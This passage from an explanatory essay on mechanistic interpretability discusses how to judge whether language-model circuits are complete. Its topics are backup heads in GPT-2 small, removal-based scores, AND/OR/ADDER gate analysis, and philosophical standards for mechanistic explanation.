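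Lists of heads also become less informative when many heads share a job. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes how models learn from examples in a prompt to label sentences with made-up words. In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. None of them carries more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of them has no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers. For such groups, the paper relies more on what the group writes as a whole than on which heads belong to it. An account of the circuit could omit one of these heads with little loss, but not the whole group.

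### Removing the whole circuit at once

Some later papers replace the millions of tests with one. They remove the entire circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness this way. In the notation above, with ∅ for a model in which everything is ablated, the score is

[F(M \ C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)].

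A perfect circuit scores 0 because nothing outside it can perform any part of the task. In the toy system, {P} scores 1 because B takes over when P is removed, while {P, B} scores 0. So this test also counts against a circuit that omits the backup. It amounts to Wang and colleagues' test with only one choice of K, the whole circuit.

Circuits can do very well when completeness is tested by removing them and measuring the accuracy that remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the circuit left accuracy at 0% in 69 of 75 cases and 0.44% in the other six. But such results don't rule out that some member of the circuit had a backup.

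To see why, suppose the toy system has an earlier part E that both P and B depend on:

- E = x
- P = E
- B = max(0, E − P)

The circuit {E, P} omits the backup, B. Removing both E and P also cuts off B's input, so B cannot take over, Y falls to 0, and the circuit gets a perfect score despite the omission. Removing only P leaves B with its input, and B takes over.

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small depend on earlier heads in the published circuit. Punzo and colleagues' search for a replacement circuit had the same limit.

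### What measurements of single parts can miss

A researcher might hope to avoid removing sets of parts by measuring each part carefully in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail. They construct a model with a primary, a backup b and an irrelevant part n. Let q be 1 while the primary works and 0 once it is gone. Both b and n are at 1 all the time, and the output, in simplified form, is

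Y = q + (1 − q)b.

When q is 1, the formula multiplies b by 0, so b does not affect Y. When q is 0, Y equals b. The irrelevant part n does not appear in the formula.

| Measurement | b | n |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of a tiny change in the part | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing the part | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it after the primary | 1 | 0 |

Because b and n differ only in the last row, any score calculated from the first three rows must be the same for both.

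B and N in the toy system illustrate the same point. Although B is silent and b is active but ignored, the argument applies to both kinds of dormancy.

The proof shows that such a model is possible, not that GPT-2 small is one. It also does not cover every kind of evidence from an intact system. Anyone who could read B's rule would see that B depends on P and that N does not, but a researcher with only the three measurements could not tell whether {P} was missing a backup.

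Both sides can use this result. Those who count dormant backups as components will say that the intact measurements miss a real difference between B and N. Their opponents will say that if B and N have the same record in the intact system, B does no more than N to explain how that system runs. The proof doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns what we can learn from the measurements.

### A better score from other heads

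Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding backups makes a circuit more complete. They used only one removal, that of the name movers, which we can call S. The loss that this removal causes in a circuit is

r(C) = F(C) − F(C \ S),

and the circuit's incompleteness is the difference between its loss and the full model's:

D(C) = |r(M) − r(C)|.

In the toy system, removing P doesn't change the full system's output but eliminates the output of the circuit {P}, so D is 1. For {P, B}, D is 0. But D compares losses and ignores how well the circuit worked before the removal. A circuit containing only N would also score 0 because it has no output to lose, so D is useful only alongside faithfulness.

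They started with a primary circuit that lacked backups, then tried several ways of filling the gap:

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 |
| Documented circuit, with the published backups | 0.30 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight heads whose importance grew most | 0.24 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight heads that mattered most after the removal | 0.18 |
| Primary circuit plus eight random heads | 0.50 |

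Adding the published backups closes a little over a third of the gap, and adding random heads closes none of it. This is good evidence that backups account for part of the primary circuit's error. No addition closes the whole gap, so the lists are incomplete even for this single removal.

The lowest score came from an alternative to Gong and colleagues' method. The alternative ranks heads by their importance after the name movers are removed, without subtracting their importance before the removal. To check whether it had found the right heads, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with each selection of eight heads, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one they got by removing the name movers and the published backups. The gap was 0.99 for their own method's selection, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the alternative's selection.

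A better completeness score doesn't show that a method has found the right parts. D is a single number, so any heads that reduce the circuit's loss by the right amount will lower it, whatever else they do.

The comparison treats the eight published heads as the right answer, although Wang and colleagues chose them with an arbitrary cut-off. A separate check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that list. Removing the rival's selection along with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much as removing Gong and colleagues' selection. The rival's heads seem to matter for many things rather than specifically standing in for name movers.

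Gong and colleagues got a similar but weaker result in eight other models, where they completed circuits that continue repeated text. Heads chosen by growth did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next most obvious candidates in only five.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, look for missing alternatives without trying every combination. They sort the connections into a part by how their signals combine. With two incoming signals, each worth 1 when present, the three types behave as follows:

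| Gate | Both present | One present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two experiments distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates. In one, the model reads an ordinary sentence and the experimenters replace one signal with its value from an altered sentence. This adds corruption, and the output drops between the first and middle columns for AND and ADDER gates but not for OR gates.

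In the other experiment, the model reads the altered sentence and the experimenters remove corruption by restoring a single signal from the ordinary sentence. This compares the last column with the middle one. The output rises for OR and ADDER gates but not for AND gates. A connection therefore belongs to an AND gate if it shows up only when corruption is added, to an OR gate if it shows up only when corruption is removed, and to an ADDER gate if it shows up both ways.

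Most automatic methods for finding circuits only add corruption, so they find at most one member of each OR gate. Which one they find can depend on the search order or a random starting point. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds. On the name task, one standard method's 1,000-connection circuits differed from one another by about 22 more connections on average when it used only the first experiment than when it used both. Disagreement between repeated runs can therefore be a sign that the circuits are missing alternatives.

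Using both experiments also produced circuits whose removal did more damage, across three tasks and a range of circuit sizes. Faithfulness changed little, which Chen and colleagues say makes it hard to show that the new circuits are better. But a faithful circuit needs only one member of an OR gate, so faithfulness was unlikely to reflect the improvement.

One way to measure completeness is to remove the whole circuit from the model. By this measure, the smallest complete circuit includes every member of an OR gate but only one member of an AND gate, because removing one is enough to stop the AND gate. A circuit can therefore count as complete while lacking a part that the intact model needs. A faithfulness test would catch this omission, but neither test is adequate alone.

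A dormant backup does not quite fit an OR gate, because an OR gate assumes that both signals are normally present. In the toy system, let x = 1 be the ordinary input and x = 0 the altered one. B is 0 on both inputs, so replacing its value on one with its value on the other changes nothing. Neither experiment therefore finds B, although both find P. If the experimenters replace only the signal that P sends to the sum, B still receives P = 1 and stays off, so Y falls to 0. The method would classify P's connection as an ADDER and omit the backup.

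Chen and colleagues' method is better suited to Wang and colleagues' imaginary model, in which two identical circuits run all the time. The backups in GPT-2 small lie between that case and full dormancy, since they contribute a little before anyone removes the name movers. In Chen and colleagues' examples from the name task, an OR gate usually joins heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The three name movers feed the output through an ADDER. A backup name mover appears as a receiver of signals from several S-inhibition heads, not as an alternative to a name mover.

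### All and only the relevant components

Philosophers have a similar standard for explanations. Baumgartner and Casini quote Craver's 2007 book, where he writes that a good explanation covers "all and only" the parts that matter to the phenomenon, along with what they do, their properties and how they are organised. Completeness roughly corresponds to "all", and minimality to "only".

Craver's standard and Wang and colleagues' criteria are more similar in wording than in function. Craver's standard applies only once we know which parts are relevant, so we can't use it to decide whether B is one of them. Wang and colleagues' criteria include their own test of relevance, which proponents of the excluding view reject.

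Craver also requires an account to describe the parts' activities, not just list the parts. In the toy system, swapping P and B changes none of the values of F. An account that lists the right parts but reverses their roles, with B normally producing the output and P taking over after a failure, would therefore meet all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a standard that would catch this mistake. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means matching a model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the internal activity it describes matches the model's, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. The account with P and B swapped fails this standard because B is at 0 in the intact system. Running {B}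 alone also fails, because B is then at 1 instead of 0.

But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard doesn't decide whether B belongs. The circuit {P}, with B fixed at 0, matches every internal value of the intact system for both inputs, and so does {P, B}. They ask that an explanation specify its inputs but say nothing about removals, and B behaves differently from N only after a removal.

Tudor Baetu raised a more practical problem in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2015). Philosophers required explanations to include every relevant feature of a mechanism, but had not said how to show that one did. Baetu suggested using mathematical models. If a simulation built only from the parts and interactions in the explanation reproduces the phenomenon, they are enough to produce it. This test is close to faithfulness and, like it, can miss backups. A simulation containing only P reproduces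 Y following x. The test would show that B was missing only if the phenomenon to reproduce included what happens after P fails.

### Three claims of completeness

Anyone who calls a circuit complete should specify which behaviour, inputs and component removals the claim covers. They should also specify what replaces the removed components' outputs, since that can change how well a backup seems to work.

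Changing the input can change the model's behavior even when no component is removed. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name. In one example, a remark about Mary's good day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Adding a sentence that repeated John instead did not have this effect. When Mary was repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior not covered by the analysis of the original sentences. A circuit that is complete for the 15 original templates may not be complete for these sentences.

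For the original templates, with ablated heads set to their averages over sentences with three different names, each view would license a different claim:

- **Backups as components:** The 26 heads are all the attention heads in the mechanism by which GPT-2 small prefers the right name. They match the model's preference when nothing is removed and when any set of them is removed from both.
- **Backups in a separate mechanism:** The 18 heads that are not backups are all the attention heads in the mechanism by which the intact model prefers the right name. A second, longer list gives all the heads in the mechanism by which it still prefers that name after losing its three name movers.
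- **Backups as background or idle parts:** The same 18 heads are all the attention heads in the mechanism by which the intact model prefers the right name. The claim covers no removals.

The first claim is false as stated, because Wang and colleagues found sets whose removal produced large mismatches. It would fit their results if it were limited to the loss of one whole group. Anyone who limited it this way would have to explain why those losses matter and others don't, but the inclusive view already required that choice of conditions.

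The second claim is easier for the longer list to meet, since it covers only one specified removal. But nobody has compiled that list. Even with its eight backups, the published circuit has an incompleteness of 0.30 for this removal, and Gong and colleagues reduced it by choosing partly different heads.

The third claim seems the most modest, but the usual test supports it only indirectly. To measure the faithfulness of an 18-head circuit, a researcher has to ablate the other 126 heads, so the result applies to a heavily damaged model. Evidence about the intact model has to come from its activity when nothing is ablated, and the eight backups already contribute a little under that condition. So even this claim needs a stated minimum contribution, below which a head can be left off a complete list.
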